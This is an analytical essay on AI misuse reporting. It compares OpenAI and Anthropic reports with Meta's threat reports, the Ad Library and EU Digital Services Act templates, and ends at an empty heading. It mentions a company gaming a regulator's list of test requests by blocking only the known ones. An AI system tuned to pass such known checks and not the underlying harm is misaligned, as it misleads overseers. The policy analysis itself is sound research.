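# Social-media transparency rules as a model for AI misuse reporting

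## What AI misuse reports contain and why social media is proposed as a model

An AI misuse report is a provider's public account of how people used its AI models for harm and what the provider did about it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published such reports since early 2024, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, since March 2025. Both companies choose which cases to publish, when to publish them and how to describe them. Social-media companies began the same way, with voluntary reports on government requests and removed posts. The European Union then made regular, standardised reporting compulsory in its Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Some scholars and legislators want similar rules for AI providers. How much the public would learn from such rules depends on what the platforms' reports have disclosed and on how closely a chatbot resembles a social network.

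### What the companies publish now

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, dated 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations, one run from Russia and the other from Iran. Antoniuk (2026) summarises both in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators controlled a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. The Iranian operators pitched articles under the names of seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not identify the outlets.

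OpenAI does grade influence operations, using the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far an operation spreads. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed an earlier campaign at only the lower end of Category 3. It describes the banned accounts as "a cluster" without giving a number.

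Anthropic publishes less often and at greater length. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out in September and covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means covertly harvesting Claude's answers to train a rival model. The company warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The report gives many figures, but each describes a single case. Even the figures for distillation campaigns cover different periods. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges for Alibaba between May and July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek over 14 days, and 3.4 million for Zhipu over 17 days, so readers cannot safely rank the three.

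Anthropic also keeps a separate page of totals. The 2025 figures below come from editions of that page (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2026). The 2026 figures come secondhand from an article in the Chinese technology press, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 (about 3%) |
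| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 (about 3%) |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 (about 11%) |

Anthropic's account bans rose nearly eightfold in the last half-year, but the totals don't establish that misuse surged. They count a ransomware author and a student who connected from an unsupported country in the same way. The description of the bans also changed between editions. The August 2025 edition referred to violations of the Usage Policy, and the January 2026 edition added breaches of the consumer and commercial terms and of the rules on supported regions. More misuse, more fake accounts, stricter enforcement or a wider definition could each have raised the number. The child-safety figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Anthropic reported 613 items to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child-exploitation material, in the first half of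 2025 and 5,005 in the second. Over the same two editions, the page's description of its detection methods expanded from matching files against known images to also using classifiers, which are models that flag suspect content.

None of these totals measures prevalence, the share of all activity that is harmful, whether or not the company caught it. The closest figure comes from the securities filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing. In it, the company estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate measures revenue rather than activity and covers every kind of rule-breaking, but neither company's latest misuse report includes a comparable figure.

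Misuse reports can use common categories where a field already has them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned into MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques widely used by security teams. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year they studied. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose these accounts because the evidence on them was detailed enough to classify, so the percentages do not describe all banned attackers. The catalogue has no code for how attackers chain techniques together, which is what distinguished the most dangerous operator in the set. That operator, a suspected state-sponsored group that had Claude run much of an espionage campaign by itself, used 30 techniques, about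 as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did.

### Misuse reports and incident reports

An incident report is a notice about one serious event, and the company usually sends it to an authority rather than to the public. The new AI laws mostly require this kind of report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Misuse qualifies if a single event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage, and the model either gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers very similar events and gives developers 72 hours. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold for providers of models it classes as posing systemic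 risk. They must report incidents that cause even one death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights.

Under these definitions, most of the misuse that OpenAI and Anthropic described in autumn 2026 would not have to be reported. A biological attack planned with a model's help would trigger all three laws if it killed enough people. The Iranian articles would probably trigger none. Anthropic also describes thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group who used Claude in break-ins, including one into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. California's threshold very likely excludes that case because people chose the targets and the loss was data, but the EU's clause on fundamental rights might cover it. Misuse that a provider stops before anyone is hurt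 generally falls outside all three laws. The proposals for periodic misuse reports are meant to address the large gap that these incident duties leave.

### The proposal to copy social media

Platform reporting grew quickly after Google first published counts of government requests in 2010. Six companies issued transparency reports in 2012, more than 60 in 2015 and 88 by 2021, according to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). In 2015, the online marketplace Etsy became the first to report on how it enforced its own rules, which is the kind of reporting most relevant to misuse. After 2021, new voluntary reporting fell steeply, and X stopped updating its transparency page. This decline is a reason to doubt that AI companies will keep publishing voluntarily.

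Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor carried the idea over to AI in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They complained that the debate on AI harms was taking place "in a data vacuum": nobody outside the companies knew how often people used chatbots to make disinformation or child-abuse images, or how often they got past the filters. For every category of harmful output they wanted a provider to publish

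- how it defines the category and detects cases,
- how often cases occurred in the reporting period,
- how it enforces its terms of service, where the output broke them, and how well that works,
- what safeguards it has against the output, and how well those work.

Their proposal covered more than misuse. It included users who trust a wrong medical or legal answer, and harmful content that nobody asked for, such as the sexualised portraits that the avatar app Lensa made from women's ordinary selfies. They argued that if companies would not publish voluntarily, policymakers should make them.

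Bommasani and colleagues wanted a more standardized report. They praised the platforms' reports for gathering information in one place, giving it a predictable structure and, in the better ones, explaining the context. They objected that the companies decided what to include, that no two reports were comparable, and that few explained how they computed their statistics. They proposed a fixed list of 100 indicators, most of them about how a developer builds and tests a model. A few concern misuse, namely the usage policy, its enforcement, how often users break it, how accurately the developer detects violations, and whether users learn of a decision and can appeal it. A company that declined to answer would still have to show the empty field and, where possible, explain why. They compared the list with six government policies, including the EU AI Act and a US bill that would have put the Federal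 Trade Commission in charge of reporting standards, and found that 57 of the 100 indicators appeared in none of them.

Some of this has since happened. Anthropic reports bans and appeals every six months, and both companies publish cases of misuse. Both also file DSA reports for the parts of their services that the Act covers, though Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the official format is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". The two companies' latest misuse reports do not include the harder items: categories set by someone outside the company, violation rates for each category, and the accuracy of detection.

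"Transparency report" is a loose label, and what platforms disclose today comes in four rather different kinds:

- case narratives, in which a company's investigators tell the story of one operation, as Meta has done for Facebook since 2017, and lately for misuse of its own AI;
- standardised counts, meaning totals in categories that a regulator has fixed;
- risk assessments, in which a company analyses the harms its service may cause and an outside auditor checks the work;
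- data access, which lets approved outsiders study a platform's internal data for themselves.

AI companies already write the narratives in misuse reports voluntarily. In August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which made it subject to the act's rules on risk assessments and data access.

### Where the analogy strains

Social media posts are largely public, so a researcher who doubts Facebook's figures on hate speech can look at the platform. Outsiders cannot check ChatGPT this way because chats are private. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes this as a reason for more reporting, since outsiders are otherwise "completely in the dark". It adds that AI providers could estimate prevalence without reading every chat by having people judge a random sample, as platforms do with posts.

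Estimating the rate of a harm from a random sample of chats works well for common harms but badly for rare ones. Suppose one chat in 100,000 involves a serious fraud. A random sample of 100,000 chats would contain one such case on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, reviewers would need roughly 100 cases, which means sampling 10 million chats. Classifiers can pick out likely cases first, as the essay suggests, but the estimate would then leave out any cases the classifiers miss, unless people also check many of the chats that weren't flagged. Since only the provider holds the chats, outsiders would have to trust the result. Bommasani and colleagues concede that platform reports have always had this weakness.

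Intent is a harder problem. A moderator can often judge a hateful post by reading it, but a request for code that scans a network for weak points looks the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or a thief. Guru and colleagues scored their 832 accounts for risk partly on clarity of intent, outside intelligence on the actor and signs of evasion, none of which a classifier can determine from a single message. The Russian operators in OpenAI's October report are an extreme case. As Bot Mutiny notes, they used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them produce any campaign material with it. A count of harmful outputs would have missed nearly all of this activity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that automation can only reduce the number of cases and that people must judge the rest. This is a fair answer for false medical advice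 or defamation, where the reviewer can see the harm in the text, but it helps much less with internal reports.

The harm also tends to happen outside the AI provider's own service. In the campaign that OpenAI described in August, the comments ChatGPT wrote were posted on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, and OpenAI had to judge their impact from view and follower counts on those services. Often a second AI provider is involved too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform". One operation could therefore appear in three companies' totals, or in none. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay partly accepts this point. Its authors had argued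 elsewhere that disinformation is best fought where it spreads, and they defend reporting by AI providers on the narrower ground that some offenders will use hosted tools anyway, for convenience or because the best models are there.

Another concern is that a detailed report shows offenders what gives them away. Anthropic compromised when it reported on a network of fake dating apps. It published the operators' web domains and app names, but told Apple and Google privately how the apps had got through app-store review. Neither proposal discusses this objection at length. The option to leave a field empty and state a reason would allow for it, but would also let a company cite security whenever a number is embarrassing. Counts carry less of this risk than narratives, since a total for fraud reveals little about how anyone was caught.

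Last, a developer who releases a model for download may be unable to see how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that reporting is infeasible for a model running on someone's own computer. They expect most people to prefer a hosted version, and would make whoever hosts it responsible for reporting. This is sensible, but the most determined offenders have the most reason to run a model themselves, and the apparent host is not always the one running the model. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. One user, probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally, believing the model was Kimi. Under the essay's rule, Moonshot would owe the public a report on that user, but it was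 Anthropic that found and published the case.

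## Meta's adversarial threat reports and its advertising library

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has published accounts of how people abuse its platforms since 2017, more than six years before OpenAI began doing so for ChatGPT. Since 2018 it has also run the Ad Library, a public database where anyone can search the ads on its platforms. The threat reports have given outside investigators leads and evidence, but they contain very little information about how common the abuse is. A different weakness emerged in the Ad Library in 2025, when it came to light that Meta's staff had worked out what officials were searching for and cleaned up those results.

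### From a blog post to a twice-yearly report

The series began under political pressure after the 2016 US election, when members of Congress wanted to know how Russia had used social media to influence voters. In September 2017, Facebook's chief security officer gave a partial answer in a blog post, reporting that about 470 fake accounts and Pages, probably run from Russia, had bought roughly 3,000 ads for about $100,000 (Stamos, 2017). Most of the ads pushed divisive messages on subjects such as race, immigration and gun rights, without mentioning the election.

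In July 2018, Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. According to Meta's list of its threat disruptions, the company announced them individually until early 2020, then published reports monthly until early 2022, quarterly until May 2025, and twice a year since December 2025.

Meta's entries on individual networks follow much the same pattern. One entry in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes a network from Russia that mainly targeted France. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. About 200 accounts followed the Pages and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts. The operators spent around $6,400 on ads, paying in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. They invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute",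 and an index that supposedly measured how independent each state really was, and were also active on Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Meta's attributions vary in precision. It linked this network to "actors in Russia", but for one that targeted Armenia's election it named ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded. Meta also posts technical indicators on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, so that other companies and researchers can look for the same operators elsewhere.

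The reports soon covered more than influence operations. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2023* (Nimmo and Gleicher, 2023) described three cyber-espionage operations in South Asia alongside six influence networks. Meta had already published separate reports on companies that sell spyware to governments. Its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) added chapters on fraud and AI, and its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) added drug cartels and "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The August 2026 report has chapters on terrorist organisations and spyware, but none on cartels or nudify apps. Meta chooses topics by how severe the harm is, how the offenders are adapting and how useful the findings would be to others. It aims to be complete only for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and calls the rest a "snapshot", so readers can't track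 a topic such as nudify apps from one edition to the next.

Meta has given two explanations for publishing less often. In the December 2025 report, it said that a twice-yearly schedule would allow "deeper analysis". The same month, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it said it was putting all its transparency reports, including this one, on that schedule "in response to increased regulatory reporting requirements", and named the Digital Services Act. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. If it was the second, a legal duty to publish one kind of report led Meta to publish another kind less often, and lawmakers who require counts from AI companies should expect some of them to publish case narratives less often too. The new schedule also delays findings that others may want to act on. A network that Meta removed in January would normally have appeared in February's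 report under the monthly schedule, but in 2026 it could wait until August.

### What outside investigators gained

The 2017 disclosure quickly helped other companies. Twitter checked the roughly 450 accounts that Facebook had shared and found that 22 had counterparts on its own service. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) traces how such exchanges became routine. Facebook sometimes let research groups, such as the company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, study a network's Pages before removing them, and the groups then published their own analyses. These analyses are much more useful than a summary to a reader who doubts Facebook's version, although the platforms never explained how they chose the groups.

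François and douek also describe a Russian operation that targeted the 2017 French election with methods much like those used in the United States. French lawmakers did not press for details, and no platform published any. Four years later, French researchers preparing for the next election still had no concrete examples to work from.

Facebook also exposed a network linked to an American ally. People associated with the French military ran the network, which targeted Mali and the Central African Republic. Politico then revealed that the French government had been sending Facebook evidence about Russian campaigns in Africa while the French network was active there. The tips may well have been accurate, but they show that governments with an interest in the outcome can influence which cases a company investigates. AI companies that take leads from security agencies face the same problem.

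### Who defines the offence, and out of how many

In the Slate essay *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek objected that the term sounds technical, when deciding what is coordinated and what is inauthentic is "far from a value-free judgment call". One of her examples was 14 large Facebook pages that appeared independent but posted the same articles from the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, at the same time and with the same text. Facebook replied that the pages did not meet its definition because the accounts behind them weren't fake. It later conceded that they had broken its separate rule on branded content. Douek wanted platforms to state their definitions clearly in advance, and Congress and the public to have a say in them.

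The choice of label also determines how much the public learns. François and douek point out that a network classed as coordinated inauthentic behaviour gets its own entry, and researchers may get its data. If Facebook classes the same network as spam, its accounts are only counted as part of a very large total. A company can therefore avoid attention by calling an operation spam, or look vigilant by applying the more serious label too broadly. François and douek do not show that Facebook did either on purpose, but they note that by 2021 Google and Twitter had both disclosed action against Spamouflage, a large Chinese operation, while Facebook's reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour left it out without explanation. Two years later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2023* (2023) included technical indicators for Spamouflage, and Rosen counted it among the largest known covert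 influence operations in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023).

Voluntary disclosure also brings blame on the companies that disclose most. By the end of August 2021, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit 3. These counts differ partly because the companies used different definitions, so they don't show that Facebook had the worst problem. François and douek found that most of the criticism still went to Facebook and Twitter. When those two companies banned accounts linked to the US conservative group Turning Point USA, critics asked why they had not acted sooner. Google did not reveal whether it had looked, and nobody complained. This uneven criticism is a fair argument for making every company report.

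François and douek also complain that the reports lack a denominator. Platforms earned praise for removing more operations, and sooner, around the 2020 US election. But without knowing how many operations existed, outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had caught a larger share of them or had classified more activity as operations.

Meta does estimate the prevalence of some harms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%, based on a labelled sample. Sampling would work badly for covert influence operations, because a post from a convincing fake persona looks like anyone else's. Meta finds these networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. The lack of a prevalence figure for influence operations is therefore partly due to the limits of sampling.

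Meta can answer its critics by pointing to the reports' stated aims, which are to inform a shared understanding of threats and to "impose accountability on the actors behind these threats". The reports serve both aims reasonably well even though they don't measure prevalence. But this accountability applies to the attackers, so judging whether Meta itself does enough requires different evidence. The case narratives from OpenAI and Anthropic have the same limitation.

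### The figures on misuse of Meta AI

The August 2026 report also breaks down harmful requests by type, which is rare in AI misuse reporting. Meta ran a classifier over requests to its chatbot, Meta AI, for about a month and grouped those it flagged as risky for cybersecurity. Nearly 92% involved developing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Remote-access trojans and reverse shells, which both let an attacker control someone else's computer, each appeared in roughly 15%. Ransomware appeared in 1.3%, and techniques for evading antivirus software and analysis in about 1%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one request can fall into several groups.

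Meta concludes that most of these users are still building their tools and few are trying to deploy them. It also warns that "what we observe is shaped by where and how we look", a warning that deserves more weight than Meta gives it. Suppose half of users' harmful requests are for exploits and half for evasion, but the classifier recognises exploit requests much more easily. It would then flag more exploit requests than evasion requests.

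| Kind of request | True number | Share caught | Number flagged | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 500 | 90% | 450 | 82% |
| Evasion | 500 | 20% | 100 | 18% |

The report would show 82% exploit requests and 18% evasion requests, although users wanted both equally often. The reported ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two catch rates, here 90 to 20, or 4.5. A bias of this size would not account for all of Meta's result, because dividing its ratio of about 92 to 1 by 4.5 still leaves roughly 20 exploit requests for every evasion request. Exploit requests are therefore probably more common, unless the classifier misses nearly all evasion requests, but the size of the gap means little until Meta publishes the catch rate for each group.

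False alarms are another problem, because Meta allows educational and defensive uses of its models and intent is hard to judge from a single request. Meta says its classifiers must balance precision (the share of flagged requests that are truly harmful) against recall (the share of harmful requests that get flagged), but it reports neither for requests to its models. It has published precision for ordinary moderation, where more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025.

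Attackers typically use several models, so someone who writes an exploit with Meta AI may ask another company's model how to hide it. Meta also suggests that AI is drawing less skilled people into cybercrime. The users Meta caught were often unskilled, and several could not do basic tasks such as gaining full control of an Android phone, but one month of data can't show whether the number of attackers is growing. Some cases also suggest that users were doing more than building tools. One user had the chatbot polish fake Meta security alerts, removing the emojis and adding device and location details to make them more believable. Another pasted in hundreds of lines of a working trojan and asked how to operate it.

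### How the Ad Library became a test to pass

The Ad Library seems to avoid the main weakness of the threat reports, because outsiders choose what to search for. A December 2025 Reuters article, *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, used internal documents to describe how Meta dealt with these searches. In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, many of them with fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

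Meta's staff knew the regulators were using the Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well the company fought scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. They described this as managing "prevalence perception". Eventually they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. The ministry declined to comment, so it is unknown whether the cleaner results influenced its decision. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" and listed keywords that regulators in other countries might search for.

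Meta denies that any of this was misleading. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that the company removes these ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. He also cited a 50% fall in users' reports of scams over the past year. Each deletion did remove a real ad, but the regulators' searches were a fair sample only as long as Meta treated the ads they found like all the others. If 10,000 scam ads are running and the searches would find 500 of them, deleting those 500 leaves the regulators with nothing to find but reduces the true number by only 5%. The fall in user reports is also weak evidence, because Meta warned in its August 2026 report that many victims of fake charities never realise they have been defrauded and so may not report it.

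Meta had better numbers internally than it published. It estimated that it showed users about 15 billion scam ads a day, according to *Meta's secrets to success*, the Online Journalism Awards' description of the Reuters investigation. Before Taiwan's government required verification, Meta calculated that about 18% of its advertising there broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or the sale of banned products. In March 2026, Meta reported publicly that it had removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. The 15 billion figure counts each time an ad was shown, while the 159 million counts individual ads, so the two can't be compared directly. The 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it doesn't measure how many it missed.

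If a regulator tested a chatbot with a known list of harmful requests, the AI company could similarly game the test by blocking those requests and leaving close variants alone. Regulators can guard against this by changing their searches or requests without notice. Unannounced searches of the Ad Library would have found real scam ads that Meta had not removed, whereas unannounced requests to a chatbot would show only how the model responds, not what its users ask for.

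## The EU's standardised content-moderation reports

The Digital Services Act gives platforms much less choice over what to publish. It requires them to publish an entry for each moderation decision and a periodic report of totals, both covering the same work. Researchers who compared the two records in May 2026 found that the figures often did not match, and in a few cases differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

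### Two records of the same work

A platform must send a user a statement of reasons when it removes their post, limits its reach, cuts off their income or suspends their account. The statement gives the measure, the facts behind it and the law or rule the user broke, and it records whether a notice prompted the measure and whether software was involved. The platform also sends a copy without personal data to the Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023 and which anyone can search or download.

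*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. It found that platforms had a lot of discretion over what to enter, because only eight of the form's 33 content fields were always compulsory. Platforms cited their own terms of service in 99.8% of the statements and the law in 0.2%. These shares are a poor guide to how much of the content was illegal, since a platform that bans threats in its terms can remove a criminal threat without considering the law.

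All but the smallest providers must publish a периodic report at least once a year, and very large services must do so twice a year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Until 2025, each company used its own format and categories. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh had already shown the effects of having no common format in 2023, when they judged platforms' transparency reports against the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for openness about moderation. The reports gave totals with little explanation of method and differed widely in what they covered.

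The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) therefore introduced a common template. Companies had to collect data for it from 1 July 2025, and the first reports came out in February 2026. A full report consists of eleven files, as Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) shows. They cover government orders, notices, own-initiative actions (moderation that no notice or order prompted), appeals, automated tools, moderators' languages and monthly users, and one file holds written explanations. The template sorts content into 17 categories and 67 subcategories. The database now uses the same ones so that outsiders can check the reports against it, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains.

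### What the comparison found

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci made that check for eight platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). They compared the totals in the platforms' first templated reports with all 630 million statements of reasons the platforms had filed in the second half of 2025. The own-initiative columns below count actions for breaches of a platform's terms, and the notice columns count actions that followed a notice from an ordinary user or organisation.

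| Platform | Own-initiative: database | Own-initiative: report | After a notice: database | After a notice: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 24,570 | 484 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 335 | 1,362 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
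| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| X | none | 20.87 million | none | 388,095 |
| YouTube | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 210,933 | 418,761 |

YouTube's own-initiative figures exclude advertising, which it reports separately. The two records nearly agree on advertising (48.98 million against 48.25 million). Wrong labels can't explain the gap for user content, because YouTube filed only about 2.9 million statements of any kind apart from those advertising decisions. Some 27 million of the actions in its report therefore have no counterpart in the database.

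A change in counting is a more likely explanation for Snapchat's notices. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the same reports by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Snapchat now counts only notices sent through its special DSA form, whereas it used to include reports that users made inside the app. Its total fell from 760,000 notices a month to about 1,000, and notices about the sexual exploitation of children fell from over 50,000 a month to about 100. The database entries probably still include actions that began with an in-app report. Snap, which owns Snapchat, discloses in its *Transparency Hub* that it changed several methods to fit the template, but a reader who compared only the totals would think that child exploitation on Snapchat had almost disappeared.

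Snap also published a second version of its report, *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), on 1 April. Trujillo and colleagues don't say which version they used, but their figure of 2,961 fits the February original. For that version, the Danish study gives about 1,070 notices a month and 44 actions per 100 reported items, which makes roughly 2,800 actions in six months if each notice concerned one item.

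Trujillo and colleagues scored each platform's database entries and report from 1 to 5. X got the lowest possible score for its entries but shared the top score, 4.67, for its report. It labelled nearly all of its roughly 220,000 entries as concerning synthetic media, and recorded practically every decision as made without automation on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. They suspect that separate teams produce the two records.

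X took a median of 31 days to file a statement and TikTok nearly 18, though the law requires filing "without undue delay". YouTube gave a link to a PDF where the template called for user numbers, and the PDF listed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

Trujillo and colleagues conclude that the platforms now use the same format but interpret its terms differently. Facebook and Instagram, for example, reported heavy use of automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. The researchers want the Commission to define such terms more precisely, allow controlled additions where a service doesn't fit the template, and check every report automatically before publication. The automatic check would have caught YouTube's link but not Snapchat's notices, because 2,961 is a valid entry, so the tighter definitions matter more.

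A shared format also doesn't guarantee informative entries. The Danish study found that the eight platforms had put about 240 million decisions under "other", nearly a third of the own-initiative decisions they reported. The share was 91% at Snapchat and 70% at Facebook. The study also points out that the reports omit how much content users post, so readers can't tell whether a platform removes a large or small part of it. Even so, the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati considers the template clear progress, because the reports it examined in 2024 were so varied that it could hardly compare them.

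The regime also deserves some credit for the mismatches, which were discovered only because the law requires two public records of the same decisions. A large disagreement between the records shows that at least one is wrong or that the company uses the same word to mean different things. Agreement is weaker evidence, since Facebook could draw both figures from the same faulty count. OpenAI's and Anthropic's misuse totals have no second record to compare them with.

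### Accuracy when violations are rare

The template requires very large services to report how well their automated moderation works. Davy had argued in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't show this without precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of violations that get flagged). All eight platforms now report both, along with accuracy, the share of all items the system classifies correctly. For user content, YouTube reported accuracy of 0.9892, precision of 0.8635 and recall of 0.0015.

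Suppose all three figures describe the same million items. An accuracy of 0.9892 means the system makes 10,800 mistakes. Recall is only 0.15%, so nearly all of these mistakes must be violations the system missed, and about 10,800 of the million items break the rules. The system catches about 16 of them. With a precision of 0.8635, it flags about 19 items in all, three of them wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
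|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 16 | 10,797 |
| Follows the rules | 3 | 989,184 |

A filter that never flagged anything would make about 10,813 mistakes, and its accuracy would also round to 0.9892.

YouTube's real system can hardly be this bad. If software correctly made even 10 million of the 30 million own-initiative decisions in YouTube's report, and these were only 0.15% of all violations, then EU users would have posted nearly 7 billion rule-breaking items in six months. YouTube more likely measured recall on a different set of items or made an error. Readers can't interpret the recall figure without a definition, and the accuracy figure looks excellent whether or not the system works.

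This matters for AI misuse, which is also rare within huge traffic. If 100 out of ten million chats involve serious fraud, a filter that flags nothing is 99.999% accurate. A useful filter might catch 90 of the frauds and wrongly flag one harmless chat in a thousand, or about 10,000 chats. Its accuracy would be lower, at about 99.9%. Its precision would be below 1%, so people would have to review the flagged chats before the provider bans anyone. A rule that required AI companies to report accuracy alone would favour the filter that flags nothing. The useful filter is better on recall, which is 90%, compared with 0% for the filter that flags nothing.

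### The template applied to ChatGPT

OpenAI's first DSA report, the free-form *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, had the same weaknesses as the platforms' early reports. It gave no error rate, only a 42% improvement on an internal test of its moderation model, without the score before or after. The report also explains why an AI company's count of illegal content can be zero. OpenAI checks content against its own terms first, and assesses whether it is illegal only if it passes that check and someone has alleged that it is illegal. All the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year were therefore based on its terms.

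For 2025, OpenAI had to use the template. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the services covered: ChatGPT and its search function, the catalogue of custom chatbots called GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. The list omits the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products, so the report doesn't cover misuse there.

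The cover letter also explains how OpenAI applied the template's categories. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of the service, although warned users can keep using it. An automated system sends the warnings, so they may well outnumber actual suspensions, and the combined total doesn't show how many people lost access. OpenAI sorts notices by what the sender alleged, even if its reviewers found a different violation or none. If it removes an item and also closes the account, it counts two actions.

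Its response times need similar care. For each broad category, OpenAI reports the median of the subcategories' median times, regardless of how many notices each subcategory received. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 notices with a median of one hour, and two others have five notices each, with medians of 100 and 200 hours. The published median would be 100 hours, although OpenAI handled at least half of the notices within about an hour. OpenAI discloses all these choices and warns that its data may not be comparable with other services' data.

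A bigger problem is that the template counts items, accounts and actions, which suits a platform where the harm is usually a post. If OpenAI bans ten accounts that belong to one Russian influence operation, the number of terminations rises by ten, but the report doesn't show that the accounts were connected or what the operators were trying to do.

*ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has been designated a very large search engine, which puts it in the Act's strictest tier. ChatGPT will soon have to publish reports every six months, with accuracy figures for each official EU language. But the duty to file in the Transparency Database applies only to online platforms. Unless the Commission also treats parts of ChatGPT as a platform, outsiders may have no second record to check its totals against.

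### Whether counting changes the work

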